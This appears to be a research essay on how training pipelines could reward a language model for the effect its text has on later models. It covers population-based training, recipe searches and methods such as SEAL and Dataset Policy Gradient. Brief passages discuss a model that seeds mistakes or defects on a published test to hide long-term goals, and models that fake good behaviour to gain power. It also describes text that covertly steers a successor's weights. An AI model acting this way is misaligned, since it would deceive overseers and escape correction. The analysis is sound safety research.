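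Now suppose A overlooks earlier mistakes, and the judge keeps only half of A's responses in conversations that contain them. B then does better than A once 23 percent of conversations contain mistakes. This threshold is already reached after the first round, and B goes on to take over.

Demski's free rider would be a fifth style that corrects mistakes as well as B does but makes none. The judge would keep more of its responses than of B's in conversations without mistakes, and at least as many in the rest, so the fifth style would gain on B as long as some conversations had no mistakes. Developers want chatbots to both avoid and correct mistakes, so a model very likely has such a style available.

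The hypothesis could still hold under the exception for a single structure. In a comment on the post, a reader describes a cousin whose school graded drafts and corrections separately. His first draft had too few errors to correct, which hurt his next grade, so he began adding typos on purpose. This worked because the same student planned both stages. According to the post, a model might do something similar if it knew it was in training and wanted to preserve its preferences, since easy corrections would earn reward without requiring it to change. But that model would already have a long-term goal, so mistake seeding could help explain why the goal persisted but not where it came from.

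Correlation might also help B. Models tend to continue in the style of the conversation so far, so B's responses would disproportionately follow B's own mistakes. A learner that kept one average reward per style across all conversations would then credit B for these easy corrections.

A common training method removes this advantage. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Soubki and colleagues used, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training scores each one relative to the group's average. All the responses in a group follow the same earlier mistake, so none gains from having an easier conversation. Training that rewarded the whole transcript, another possibility the post considers, would instead credit the earlier mistake directly, as reinforcement learning ordinarily does within an episode.

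### What scraped text would need

Credit by correlation would work through scraped text only if a model trained on its own earlier writing while it still wrote in much the same way. Frequent warm starts could make this happen. The model's own text would also have to make up enough of the corpus to change its loss noticeably. On the open web, many models contribute text and each trains on what the others wrote, much as the rotated learners inherited one another's actions, so a competitor's model can benefit from easy text it didn't write.

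The training procedure would also have to keep a score for each way of writing, based on how low the loss was in periods when the model wrote that way. Next-token training keeps no such score. A high reward in reinforcement learning strengthens the action that came before it, but a low prediction loss just leaves less to correct.

In the stock phrase example, the model both writes and predicts the phrase with probability p, and the phrase appears in the corpus at rate q. The average slope of the squared-error loss is 2(p − q). The loss is 0.25 if p and q are both 0.5, and 0.16 if both are 0.2. The slope is zero in both cases, so training does not reinforce the writing habit that led to the lower loss. The same holds for the logarithmic loss. Optimisers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients and squared gradients, but not of losses.

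If the corpus resembles the model's own writing, the model may use its own tendencies as evidence about what comes next. As janus notes, it isn't obvious what a model should output when predicting itself. Correlation matters here too, but as evidence for a prediction, and the loss still rewards the model only for matching the recorded text.

The prisoner's dilemma environment tests learning algorithms and is harder to apply to a finished language model. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a later post from Krueger's team, proposes checking whether a pretrained model is consequence-blind (janus's term) by fine-tuning it in the environment with rewards for the current round only. Those rewards favour defection, so cooperation would be a warning sign. But a model might also cooperate because it imitates cooperative behaviour in its training data, and a model with long-term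 goals might recognise the published test and defect to hide those goals.

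## Selection among training runs and recipes

Developers often replace a model without carrying over its weights, but they usually reuse its *training recipe* with some changes. The recipe is the architecture, data rules, settings and code that turn data into a model. Developers keep the changes that seem to work. Any process that compares whole training runs or recipes and keeps the better ones is an *outer loop* around the gradient steps inside each run.

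Choosing among training recipes can favor a way of writing without computing a gradient. Suppose a recipe produces models that write predictable text. Later models from the same recipe train on that text and get a lower loss because of it, so the developer keeps the recipe. The model that wrote the text never changes, but the recipe's next models will write the same way.

### Population-based training

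Researchers have tested this kind of credit with an outer loop called *population-based training* (PBT). Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings such as the learning rate that gradient descent doesn't adjust itself. PBT trains a group of models in parallel, each with its own weights and hyperparameters, and repeats four operations:

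1. Each model takes a number of gradient steps on its training loss.
2. The program evaluates each model on the measure the developer cares about. This can differ from the training loss, and it needn't be differentiable.
3. The program overwrites the weights and hyperparameters of a weak model with copies of a stronger model's.
4. It changes the copied hyperparameters slightly at random, and training continues.

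In the version of population-based training (PBT) that Krueger and colleagues used, the outer loop replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth after every T gradient steps, where T is the *interval*. It then perturbs every learner's hyperparameters. Because PBT copies weights many times in a single run, it can directly favour weights that happen to change their own future data, whereas most methods for tuning hyperparameters can influence the weights only indirectly.

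### Making the next question easier

The supervised test is the toy problem from the start of this report, in which guessing above 0.5 for the second of two random numbers removes the variation from the first at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Always guessing just above 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the first, for a total of 1.25.

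Gradient descent gets no signal from this saving, and on average it pulls the guess back towards zero. But the individual numbers are random, so the guesses wander, and now and then a learner's guess goes above 0.5. That learner will probably have a low loss at the next step. If PBT scores the learners then, it copies the high guess to others. It may also favour low learning rates among these learners, since a low rate slows the guess's return to zero.

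Krueger and colleagues found that learners almost never exploited the incentive when trained without an outer loop, but often did under PBT with large populations. They saw the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own last move. They compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and PBT produced cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval between PBT steps was short enough. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that profits from its own influence, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

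PBT might reward such learners because it evaluates them over a longer period than a single gradient step does. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a policy gradient that adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over the last T steps. With this outer loop, agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than one. At T = 1 the total is only the current reward, which cooperating lowers.

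With PBT, some agents cooperated even at T = 1, so the longer period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspect that PBT assigns credit by correlation. In an example from their appendix, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 0.5, and PBT copies it onto another. Two steps later, both defectors are facing their own past defections and earning −0.5, while the cooperators still earn 0. PBT then starts to overwrite the defectors with cooperators, even though it uses only one step's reward.

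### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, the same rotation through copies of the environment that stopped Q-learning agents from cooperating. Each learner moves to a different copy at every step, so if there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, none returns to a copy before the next comparison. A learner that makes the next question easier therefore helps whichever learner arrives next. Because PBT ranks learners against each other, the helpful learner's standing now worsens relative to the one it helped.

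In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without PBT, except in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Swapping did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news site. The site has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network predicts which type of article the reader will click, and the site puts that type at the top. Readers become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. Seeing an article always makes that type of reader more interested in its topic. The recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by changing readers' tastes or by driving readers away.

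Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using 20 recommenders in each. PBT copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps and did not change the hyperparameters. Accuracy rose faster with PBT, but readers' interests also changed faster and changed more overall. The mix of readers changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps typically only one type remained.

A more accurate recommender might change its audience more even without any extra incentive, so it is more useful to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. PBT caused less change than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60 percent, and more when it was above. This fits the idea that only fairly good recommenders can benefit from changing their audience. The simulation guarantees some drift by design, so it can't be used to estimate how much a real news site would change its readers. The result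 depended on the reader types starting out about equally common, and on the mix of readers changing faster than their interests.

Context swapping had no significant effect on the drift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning worse. In the simpler tests, the best honest answer is the same in every copy of the environment. On the news site, the copies start with identical readers and then diverge, so a recommender that moves to another copy at every step keeps getting readers that other recommenders have shaped. Krueger and colleagues consider the technique unsuitable for such cases.

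### What a search over recipes would need

For language models, the recipe takes the place of the learner's weights, and one turn of the outer loop covers everything from training an author model to judging its successor. Three conditions have to hold before such a loop can favour recipes whose models write predictable text:

1. The recipes must vary in ways that affect how their models write, and what works must carry over to later recipes.
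2. A recipe, or a later recipe derived from it, must train or be tested on data that its own earlier models influenced.
3. The score must reflect that influence, and by more for the recipes that caused it than for their competitors.

A search with fixed data doesn't satisfy the second condition. Suppose the developer assembles a training corpus D and a test set V before the search starts, and gives recipe r the score

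S(r) = −L(θ(r, D), V)

where θ(r, D) are the weights that the recipe produces from D. The text that those weights would go on to write appears nowhere in this formula. Two recipes whose models predict V equally well get the same score, even if one would fill the web with stock phrases.

If the developer fixes only V and keeps refreshing D from the web, earlier models' text can affect the score. A recipe would gain if its models' writing helped later models predict V, but not if it only made the new corpus more predictable.

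Even a test on fresh web text might not distinguish competing recipes, because all their models publish on the same web. Suppose, in the stock phrase example, that a developer compares a recipe whose models use the phrase in half their documents with one whose models never use it. If each recipe had a separate web, where its models wrote 40 percent of the documents, the successors' losses would be 0.24 and 0.16, and the developer would choose the second recipe. On a shared web where each recipe's models write 20 percent of the documents, the phrase appears in 30 percent of all documents, and both successors have a loss of 0.21. Much like context swapping, sharing the web means that the second recipe gets no advantage from making the web more predictable.

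The difference can return if the developer compares recipes over time. If everyone used the first recipe for one generation and the second for the next, the loss on fresh text would fall from 0.24 to 0.16, and the developer might credit the new recipe. The difference can also return if each recipe has its own supply of data, as when each candidate model writes training examples for its own successor. These examples never mix with those from other recipes, so the benefits of a recipe's predictable writing stay with that recipe.

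### Recipe searches in 2026

AI agents now run recipe searches with little human help. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster. Karpathy's system, autoresearch, has since become a benchmark. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains that the agent may edit the training script, which does not include the data preparation or evaluation code. The score is the loss on a fixed set of validation text.

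Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ran 1,197 trials across three tasks and kept 45 changes. One task scored language models on a fixed sample of web text, and agents lowered that score by 0.81 percent over 900 trials. An external program did the scoring, so agents could not print a better result themselves. In *AutoData* (2026), agents searched for rules that select pretraining documents and tested each rule by training a small model. The outputs of the small models in these searches are not published, so they never return to those models as training data.

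Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied PBT itself to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained groups of eight models by reinforcement learning on puzzles, programming and office tasks. On all four benchmarks, the groups did better on average than eight independent runs with the same computing budget. The outer loop acts directly on the weights, as in Krueger's experiments, but it selects on a fixed set of validation tasks, and no model's answers change the tasks that later models face. The groups were also smaller than the smallest population in Krueger's comparison.

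*AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to meeting the second condition. Its agents improve the data for fine-tuning a language model. Every round restarts from the same base model, so only the recipe and a pool of training examples carry over. When a round's results show that the model lacks a skill, a separate agent can write new examples for it, and the accepted ones join the pool. Later rounds can therefore train on data that exist because of earlier results. Adding this agent raised the score on an instruction-following test by 3.4 points. The tests stayed fixed, however, so easily predicted examples would not have raised scores unless they also improved the model's answers.

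Some developers select models with live users instead. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt and vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on the site in one month before releasing Llama 4, and that the site allowed some companies to publish only their best result. Unlike a test set, voters can change. If people grow used to one company's style and start to prefer it, that company's later models may gain votes because of what its earlier models did. This would help the company only against competitors. All 27 variants would face the same voters, so choosing among them would not reward any variant for having shaped those voters' taste.

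### How many bits a choice supplies

An outer loop makes few decisions compared with gradient descent. The essay *Measuring Optimization Power* gives one way to compare them in bits. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that a random choice would do at least as well. The best of N equally likely runs has a one in N chance of being picked at random, so choosing it supplies log₂ N bits. That is 4.8 bits for Meta's 27 variants and 10.2 for 1,197 trials.

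These figures are upper limits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a tighter limit on how far picking the best of n samples can shift the distribution they came from:

log n − (n − 1)/n

This uses natural logarithms and comes to 3.4 bits for 27 samples. Variants of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less to choose between. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how much a company could inflate its score by testing 27 related variants. Depending on how similar the variants were, the effect matched that of 5 to 19 independent tries, which would supply 2.3 to 4.2 bits.

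PBT can supply more because it selects repeatedly. When it replaces the worst fifth of a large population with copies of the best fifth, the best fifth's share doubles from 20 to 40 percent, which is 0.4 bits by the same measure of distribution shift. Over 1,000 gradient steps, selecting every 100 steps allows ten selections and about 4 bits, while selecting at every step allows up to 400 bits, as long as training keeps producing new differences to select from. This helps explain why short intervals mattered so much in Krueger's tests.

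Generations of large language models are much slower. A company that released two generations a year and chose the best of eight recipes each time would supply at most 6 bits a year. By contrast, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that pretraining gets a signal from every token, worth up to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is almost 17 bits per token, and Kimi K2 trained on 15 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning falls in between, at roughly one bit per episode according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

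A few choices can have more effect than their bit count suggests. According to the essay on reinforcement learning, the method can greatly improve a model in as few as ten steps, because its few bits all concern the rewarded task. The same could be true of recipes. Pretraining's trillions of bits contain nothing about how the author model's text will affect its successor, so even a weak outer loop could be the only source of that information. A single choice can also have a large effect on a model's writing. Whether to include a reward such as OpenAI's "Nerdy" one is a one-bit decision, but if it is included, gradient descent trains the model to earn it.

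A developer can also easily waste its few bits on chance differences. Yang and Chen examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard, and 391 were too small to be statistical evidence that the higher-ranked model was better, even before any correction for hidden variants. Luck would decide most choices between recipes made on margins like these. The effect of an author model's style on its successor's loss would have to stand out from that noise and from the effects of every other difference between the recipes.

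### Researchers and markets as outer loops

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, and a developer who keeps the one that did best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last, this selection would favour doing so, but with only about 10 bits of selection. Carlsmith also counts researchers' own trial and error, jokingly called "grad student descent", as an outer loop. He judges it weak enough, compared with gradient descent, to ignore when estimating how likely training is to produce models that fake good behaviour to gain power later.

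Comparing researchers' trial and error with gradient descent is less conclusive for scraped text, because ordinary gradient descent gives a model no credit for its successor's loss. Fixed test sets and a shared web are better reasons to expect little from that trial and error.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that earlier discussions paid too little attention to developers' choices. Companies test a trained model before release and change the training if they dislike the results, which can remove behaviour that the training reward favoured. The same tests may also favour models that hide bad motives well. Developers who read their models' output would probably notice predictable writing, such as stock phrases, and work against it, much as OpenAI did with the goblins. This outer loop of testing and retraining can therefore oppose the incentive for predictable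 writing as well as reveal it.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence on outcomes even though nobody runs a gradient through that influence:

- The model itself searches for the prediction with the best expected score.
- Selection pressures other than gradient descent act on it, such as PBT or economic competition.
- It learns from historical data only, and then generalises to a setting where it can affect the outcome.
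- Developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating.

Gradient descent and selection can behave very differently, as Hudson's example of an intensive care unit shows. The unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. Gradient descent never settles, because forecasts above the threshold turn out too high and forecasts below it turn out too low. But a search that kept whichever forecast scored best would settle on exactly 70 percent, which has an expected squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.65 for a forecast of 90 percent and 0.58 for one of 20 percent. Because 70 percent is not above the threshold, these patients would not get the extra care, and 90 percent of them would die.

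Hudson's second route works through economic competition, which nobody has to design. Companies whose models sell well can afford to train more of them, and competitors copy what they can of the recipes. This outer loop selects for revenue, which depends only indirectly on a successor's prediction loss and much more directly on customers' habits. A company could therefore profit from having accustomed people to its models' style even if that style made the web no easier to predict.

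## Objectives that score an author by the model trained on its text

The routes described so far give an author model credit only by accident, if at all, but a developer can do so deliberately by training the author model to write text that makes its successor score well. Researchers have built such systems since 2018. One from 2026 approximates the missing derivative well enough to control which way hundreds of chosen weights in the successor move.

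The systems share one objective. The author model, with weights θ₁, writes a dataset D. A training procedure A turns D into a successor with weights A(D), and a measure Φ gives that successor a score. The developer looks for the θ₁ that maximises

E[Φ(A(D))], where the author model writes D

and E is the average over everything it might write. This is a *lineage objective*, because it scores one model by the results of the next.

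Φ could be the successor's accuracy on an exam, its negative loss on some chosen text, or any other property of the successor. L₂ doesn't quite fit the formula because it uses D both to train the successor and to test it, so the score would have to be Φ(A(D), D). The systems below that train a successor all use fixed tests or targets, so the author model's text can raise the score only by changing what the successor learns.

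### One reward for each training run

The most direct method treats the successor's training run as a black box. The author model writes a dataset, the developer trains a successor on it and measures Φ, and a policy gradient uses that one number as the reward for the entire dataset.

*Learning to Simulate* (Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker, 2018) used this method before language models could write useful training data. The author was a small policy that chose the settings of a simulator, which then produced labelled examples. A second model trained on these examples, and the policy's reward was that model's validation accuracy minus a running average of earlier rewards. In one test, the simulator was too simple to reproduce the real data. Because the reward depended on accuracy rather than realism, the policy settled on data that looked clearly different from the test set but still trained a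 classifier to separate the test examples well.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a language model that writes its own training text. In the main experiment with the paper's system, SEAL, Qwen2.5-7B reads a short passage and writes a list of its implications, called a *self-edit*. A copy of the model is fine-tuned on this text and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model writes five self-edits for each passage, and only the one that improves the answers most earns a reward.

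SEAL applies the reward by fine-tuning the model on the winning self-edits. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with a training run in place of the usual checker. Zweiger and colleagues had first tried two standard policy-gradient methods, but found the training unstable. After two rounds with 50 passages each, they compared the results with several alternatives:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
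|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications from the model before rewards | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications from the rewarded model | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Much of the gain came from including implications at all. The rewards added another 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 points when one model learned 200 passages together, although the author model had only earned rewards for passages learned one at a time. The rewarded self-edits became more detailed. Prompting for longer ones also helped, but the rewards still improved the results by a similar margin on top of that.

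In a second experiment, the self-edit specified training settings and ways to transform a few example puzzles. The share of self-edits that led to a correct solution rose from 20 to 72.5 percent on eight puzzles selected because a small model could solve them with the right settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes a model, but SEAL restricts it to data and settings for a fixed training procedure.

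As in a warm start, the same weights have two roles in SEAL. They write the self-edit, and they are the starting point for the fine-tuning that follows. Changing them therefore affects the reward both through the text and through the starting point. SEAL computes the effect through the text and puts a stop-gradient on the effect through the starting point. Ordinary retraining from a warm start does the reverse, leaving out the effect through the text.

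The method is slow because each reward requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The two rounds needed about 500 rewards, which would take roughly four to six hours if run one after another. Zweiger and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the method to train a dedicated model that writes pretraining corpora for future models. That model's weights would then depend directly on how well those future models performed.

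*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One copy, the teacher, writes sets of 64 maths problems with answers. The other, the student, trains on each set for ten steps of reinforcement learning. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's accuracy on hard problems, each of which the original model had failed in all of 128 attempts. The teacher never sees these hard problems. Every problem in a set that the teacher writes receives the same reward, averaged over several student runs to reduce noise. The training program then resets the student to its earlier weights, unless the rewards have been high enough to keep the improved version.

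Students that trained only on hard problems from the MATH benchmark solved 9.6 percent of the held-out hard problems within 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's most successful problem sets raised this by 9.3 percentage points. Only about a third of the teacher's problems had fully correct answers, but the reward didn't depend on correctness, and students could apparently learn from a well-posed question with a wrong answer.

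In both SEAL and this teacher–student system, a score from a trained model updates the weights that wrote its training text.

### A reward for every text

A single reward for a whole dataset doesn't show which texts helped and which did harm. That is tolerable for 64 maths problems, but in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained successors on as many as 98,304 texts at a time. They estimate that rewarding whole datasets could take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning. Their alternative, the *Dataset Policy Gradient* (DPG), calculates a separate reward for each text.

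DPG multiplies the successor's loss on each text xᵢ by a number wᵢ, its *example weight*. All the example weights equal 1, so training proceeds as it would without them. But the software can now calculate how Φ would change if one text counted slightly more:

reward for xᵢ = ∂Φ/∂wᵢ, at wᵢ = 1

To do so, it includes the successor's training run in its record of operations and works backwards from Φ through every gradient step. A derivative taken through a training process in this way is called a *metagradient*. For a successor that takes a single plain gradient step of size η, from weights φ to φ′, the formula is short:

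∂Φ/∂wᵢ = −η ∇Φ(φ′) · ∇ℓ(xᵢ; φ)

Here ℓ(xᵢ; φ) is the loss on text xᵢ, and the dot product measures how closely two directions align. Training on xᵢ moves the weights along −∇ℓ, so the text gets a positive reward if that movement raises Φ.

A policy-gradient update then trains the author model on these rewards. Backpropagation carries the gradient from Φ back to each text but can't pass through the randomly sampled tokens, so the policy gradient covers the rest of the path to θ₁.

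The stock phrase example shows how the two parts combine. People use the phrase in a third of their documents and the author model uses it in half, so the successor estimates its frequency at r = 0.4. Let Φ be minus the successor's loss on documents by people, for which the best estimate would be one third. At r = 0.4, Φ falls with r at a slope of −0.133. In a corpus of N documents, giving more weight to one document moves r by 0.6/N for each unit of weight if the document contains the phrase, and by −0.4/N if it doesn't. The rewards are therefore −0.08/N and 0.053/N. The derivatives of the log-probability are 2 and −2, as before, so the average update per document is

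0.5 × 2 × (−0.08/N) + 0.5 × (−2) × (0.053/N) = −0.133/N

and the author model's 0.4N documents bring the total to −0.053. This equals the true slope of Φ in p, the author model's rate of using the phrase, and it pushes p down towards one third. With a million documents, an estimate from one training run would have a standard deviation below 0.001. If every document received Φ itself as its reward, the standard deviation would be almost 300.

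The outcome depends heavily on Φ. If the developer measured the loss on the successor's own corpus and held that corpus fixed, every reward would be zero, because r = 0.4 already minimises the loss there. Even DPG would then not reveal the incentive to write predictably. To reveal it, the developer would have to count how each text changes the test, or choose a Φ that favours predictable successors, such as minus the successor's loss on text it generates itself. That loss is r(1 − r), and its slope in p is 0.08, the same as for L₂.

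Thrush and colleagues prove that the DPG update is close to the true gradient of the lineage objective. The two differ because DPG measures the effect of giving a text slightly more weight, while the true gradient measures the effect of the author model writing such texts slightly more often. Both changes have the same average effect on the successor's gradient steps, but they affect the random variation between batches differently, since counting one text twice adds more noise than drawing two texts separately. The proof bounds the effect of this difference, and the bound is small if the batches are large and the learning rate is low enough that training doesn't move the successor far. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and a bowl-shaped loss, so it doesn't strictly cover language models trained with other optimisers.

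### A QR code in a model's weights

Thrush and colleagues tested DPG on deliberately strange targets. The author model was always a version of Llama 3.2 prompted to rephrase Wikipedia articles, and the prompt contained no information about the target.

The first target was a QR code of 21 by 21 squares. Each square corresponded to one weight in the output layer of the successor, the small model GPT-2. Φ was highest if training raised the weights for squares of one colour and lowered the weights for the other. The author model received 200 updates, and for each one a fresh copy of GPT-2 trained for 96 steps on 98,304 rephrased articles. By the end, training GPT-2 on the author model's text changed those 441 weights in the pattern of a scannable QR code. Thrush and colleagues had the resources to run this experiment only once.

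They used a smaller image, the number 67 in 42 squares, to compare versions of the method. Only the version that took the metagradient through all 96 training steps with the Adam optimiser got every square right, and it needed a second run with different articles to do so. The text still looked like ordinary, if sometimes clumsy, rephrasing, so a reader would have been unlikely to notice that it carried an image.

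Other targets visibly changed the author model's text. When Φ was minus the successor's loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the author model learned to rephrase English articles in that language. Simpler rewards, such as a classifier's estimate that a text was in the right language, mostly failed, and in the rare successes the author model only repeated a few words. When Φ was minus the loss on an arbitrary 32-character identifier, the author model learned to write the identifier into its text, though it had never appeared in the model's earlier output. In these experiments, the successor took only one training step for each update of the author model.

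DPG worked well only when the metagradient accounted for how Adam rescales the successor's training steps. Thrush and colleagues tried plain gradient descent with up to 14 learning rates, but the author model failed to learn the identifier or the target languages, and its text did not reproduce the 67.

The plain version partly succeeded in a further test. Thrush and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 Base, which had played no part in calculating the rewards, on ten million tokens from each author model. They then measured its *perplexity* (lower means better prediction) on Spanish text. Training on the Adam version's output lowered perplexity from 163 to 20. The plain version's output wasn't in Spanish but still lowered it to 34, while output from the author model before any rewards lowered it only to 145. So an author model scored on one successor can learn to write text that also changes another,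 at least if the two are closely related.

*Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026) uses metagradients on a smaller scale. For each problem, a model writes a few practice examples, trains on them temporarily, then attempts the problem. Backpropagating the result through that temporary training produces a reward for writing better examples. Here too, the reward updates the weights of the model that wrote the training text.

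### What web scraping lacks

These methods work because one developer controls the whole loop. The author model is still in training when the reward arrives, so its next texts come from updated weights. The developer also has a record of each text's author model and prompt, which scraped pages lack.

The developer also scores the successor in order to train the author model. DPG requires the successor's training run to be one differentiable program, with Φ chosen in advance. A competitor who trains on scraped pages has no reason to calculate rewards for another company's model. In the experiments, successors trained on different datasets start from the same weights, so a consistent difference between their scores must come from the text. Between two real generations, the architecture, the rest of the corpus and the computing budget usually change as well.

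The loop also has to repeat many times. The QR code took 200 updates of the author model, and the teacher of maths problems was allowed up to 200. A company that released two model generations a year would take a century to reach 200.

A habit learned in such a loop might still reach the web. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread well beyond the personality that had been rewarded for it. Similarly, an author model rewarded in the laboratory for its effect on successors might write the same way for ordinary users, who would post the text where crawlers collect it. The experiments above did not test for this.

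### Predicting a text's value before training on it

A developer can shorten the loop with a grader that estimates how useful a text would be as training data. If the grader gives text x the estimate V(x), the author model's update is

E[V(x) ∇log P(x; θ₁)]

The reward is available as soon as the author model has written x, even if the successor hasn't trained on x or doesn't exist yet. Training the author model therefore doesn't require L₂, which arrives only after that training is over. However, the reward is for a predicted effect, so the author model also learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

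Some graders estimate the effect of actually training on a text. *INFUSER* (2026) rewards a generator of training problems with *influence scores*, which approximate the metagradient because computing it exactly is intractable for large models. In *Optimsyn*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate a text's influence by checking whether its gradient, adjusted for Adam, points in the same direction as the gradient on a validation set. They found that a synthetic text could be close in meaning to real ones yet influence learning very differently.

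In that system, though, the reward, an influence score, updates only an 8-billion-parameter model that writes guidelines for each source document. A much larger model follows the guidelines to write the training text, a question and answer. The larger model's weights stayed fixed, and its writing changed because the guidelines did. The resulting data raised a successor's accuracy on history questions to 57.0 percent, against 52.8 percent for the best existing dataset in the comparison.

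*Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the question writer without training a student on each question. The questions are for *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model answers a question and is then trained to match a stronger teacher's token probabilities more closely. The question writer starts as a copy of the student. To grade a new question, a frozen student answers it, and its probabilities are compared with the teacher's at every token. The reward is high where the probabilities differ but the teacher still favours tokens that the student considers likely. Sun and colleagues describe this reward as a surrogate for learning value.

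A small Qwen3 model averaged 25.7 percent on six maths benchmarks before distillation. Its average rose to 41.1 percent after distillation on questions from the writer before it had been rewarded, 43.0 percent with an existing bank of real questions, and 46.2 percent with questions from the rewarded writer. The rewarded writer's questions also produced the best average for the other five student-teacher pairs in maths and coding, but some gains were small. One coding student rose only from 19.7 to 21.2 percent. Sun and colleagues also repeated the procedure with an already improved student, creating a short lineage of models. The average on three coding benchmarks rose from 40.5 percent after the first round to 41.0 percent after the third.

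A writer could raise its reward by eliciting long answers or by repeating one kind of question, so Sun and colleagues added a penalty for each. Removing either penalty lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks they checked.

Sundaram and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simpler grader, which rewards problems that are moderately difficult for the student. They trained three teachers with it, and students learned little or nothing from one of them. Problems from teachers trained with this grader scored 11 on a measure that counts the distinct ideas in a set of problems, compared with about 35 for the original model's problems and 32 to 35 for those from teachers rewarded for measured progress.

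A grader could also reward the predictable writing that DPG does not reward when the test corpus is fixed. It would only need to score each text by how easily a reference model predicts it. This is similar to the predictability filter in the warm-start case, but the successor does not have to inherit any weights.

### Models rewarded for training other models

AI agents can now run training experiments, which gives researchers another way to reward one model for another's performance. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for ideas to improve a small language model's training. Another model turned each idea into code, and a program ran the experiment. In one task, the Qwen3 model's reward was one divided by the trained model's validation loss. Each update compared 128 ideas, and running them all at once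 took 1,024 GPUs.

The average reward rose, but the best ideas did not improve. In a second task, training a model to solve maths problems, average accuracy rose from 25.3 to 34.3 percent over 40 rounds, counting failed experiments as zero. The researchers' starting recipe reached 48.0 percent. In the language-model task, the idea writer increasingly proposed one of two simple changes, which made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. A search that kept good ideas without updating any weights did better, reaching 69.4 percent on the maths task.

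The reward in these experiments depends on the loss or accuracy of a newly trained model, and it updates a model that writes text. But that text proposes changes to the code, and the training data stay fixed. A proposal can earn credit for a better architecture or learning rate, though none of its words enter the new model's training data. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) similarly rewards a model for ideas that improve a machine-learning solution when a second, frozen model implements them.

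*AutoTrainess* (2026) evaluates agents that fine-tune four small base models for tests of mathematics, coding, health and other subjects. A benchmark score alone doesn't change an agent's weights, but a developer could use it as a reward for reinforcement learning.

If the agent wrote fine-tuning examples during such a task, they would be part of the same episode as its code. A policy gradient on the trained model's score would then credit the tokens in those examples too, and so update the weights that generated them. If the agent had a separate, frozen model write the examples, the gradient would credit the agent's instructions to that model but not the examples themselves.

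## How to tell whether a training pipeline contains such a path

Developers can accidentally build a path from a text's later effects to the weights that produced it, and the name of a training method doesn't show whether it has one. "Reinforcement learning", for example, covers procedures that reward a single answer and procedures that reward the outcome of a long project. One has to work out how late a consequence can arrive and still affect a weight update.

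### Two meanings of "episode"

Developers who use reinforcement learning divide training into episodes, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith uses the term *intuitive episode* for this natural-seeming stretch of time with a reward at the end. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time after an action in which its consequences can directly change the gradients the model receives. The two often coincide because developers tend to reset the environment after each reward, but calling something an episode doesn't stop actions in it from affecting the next one.

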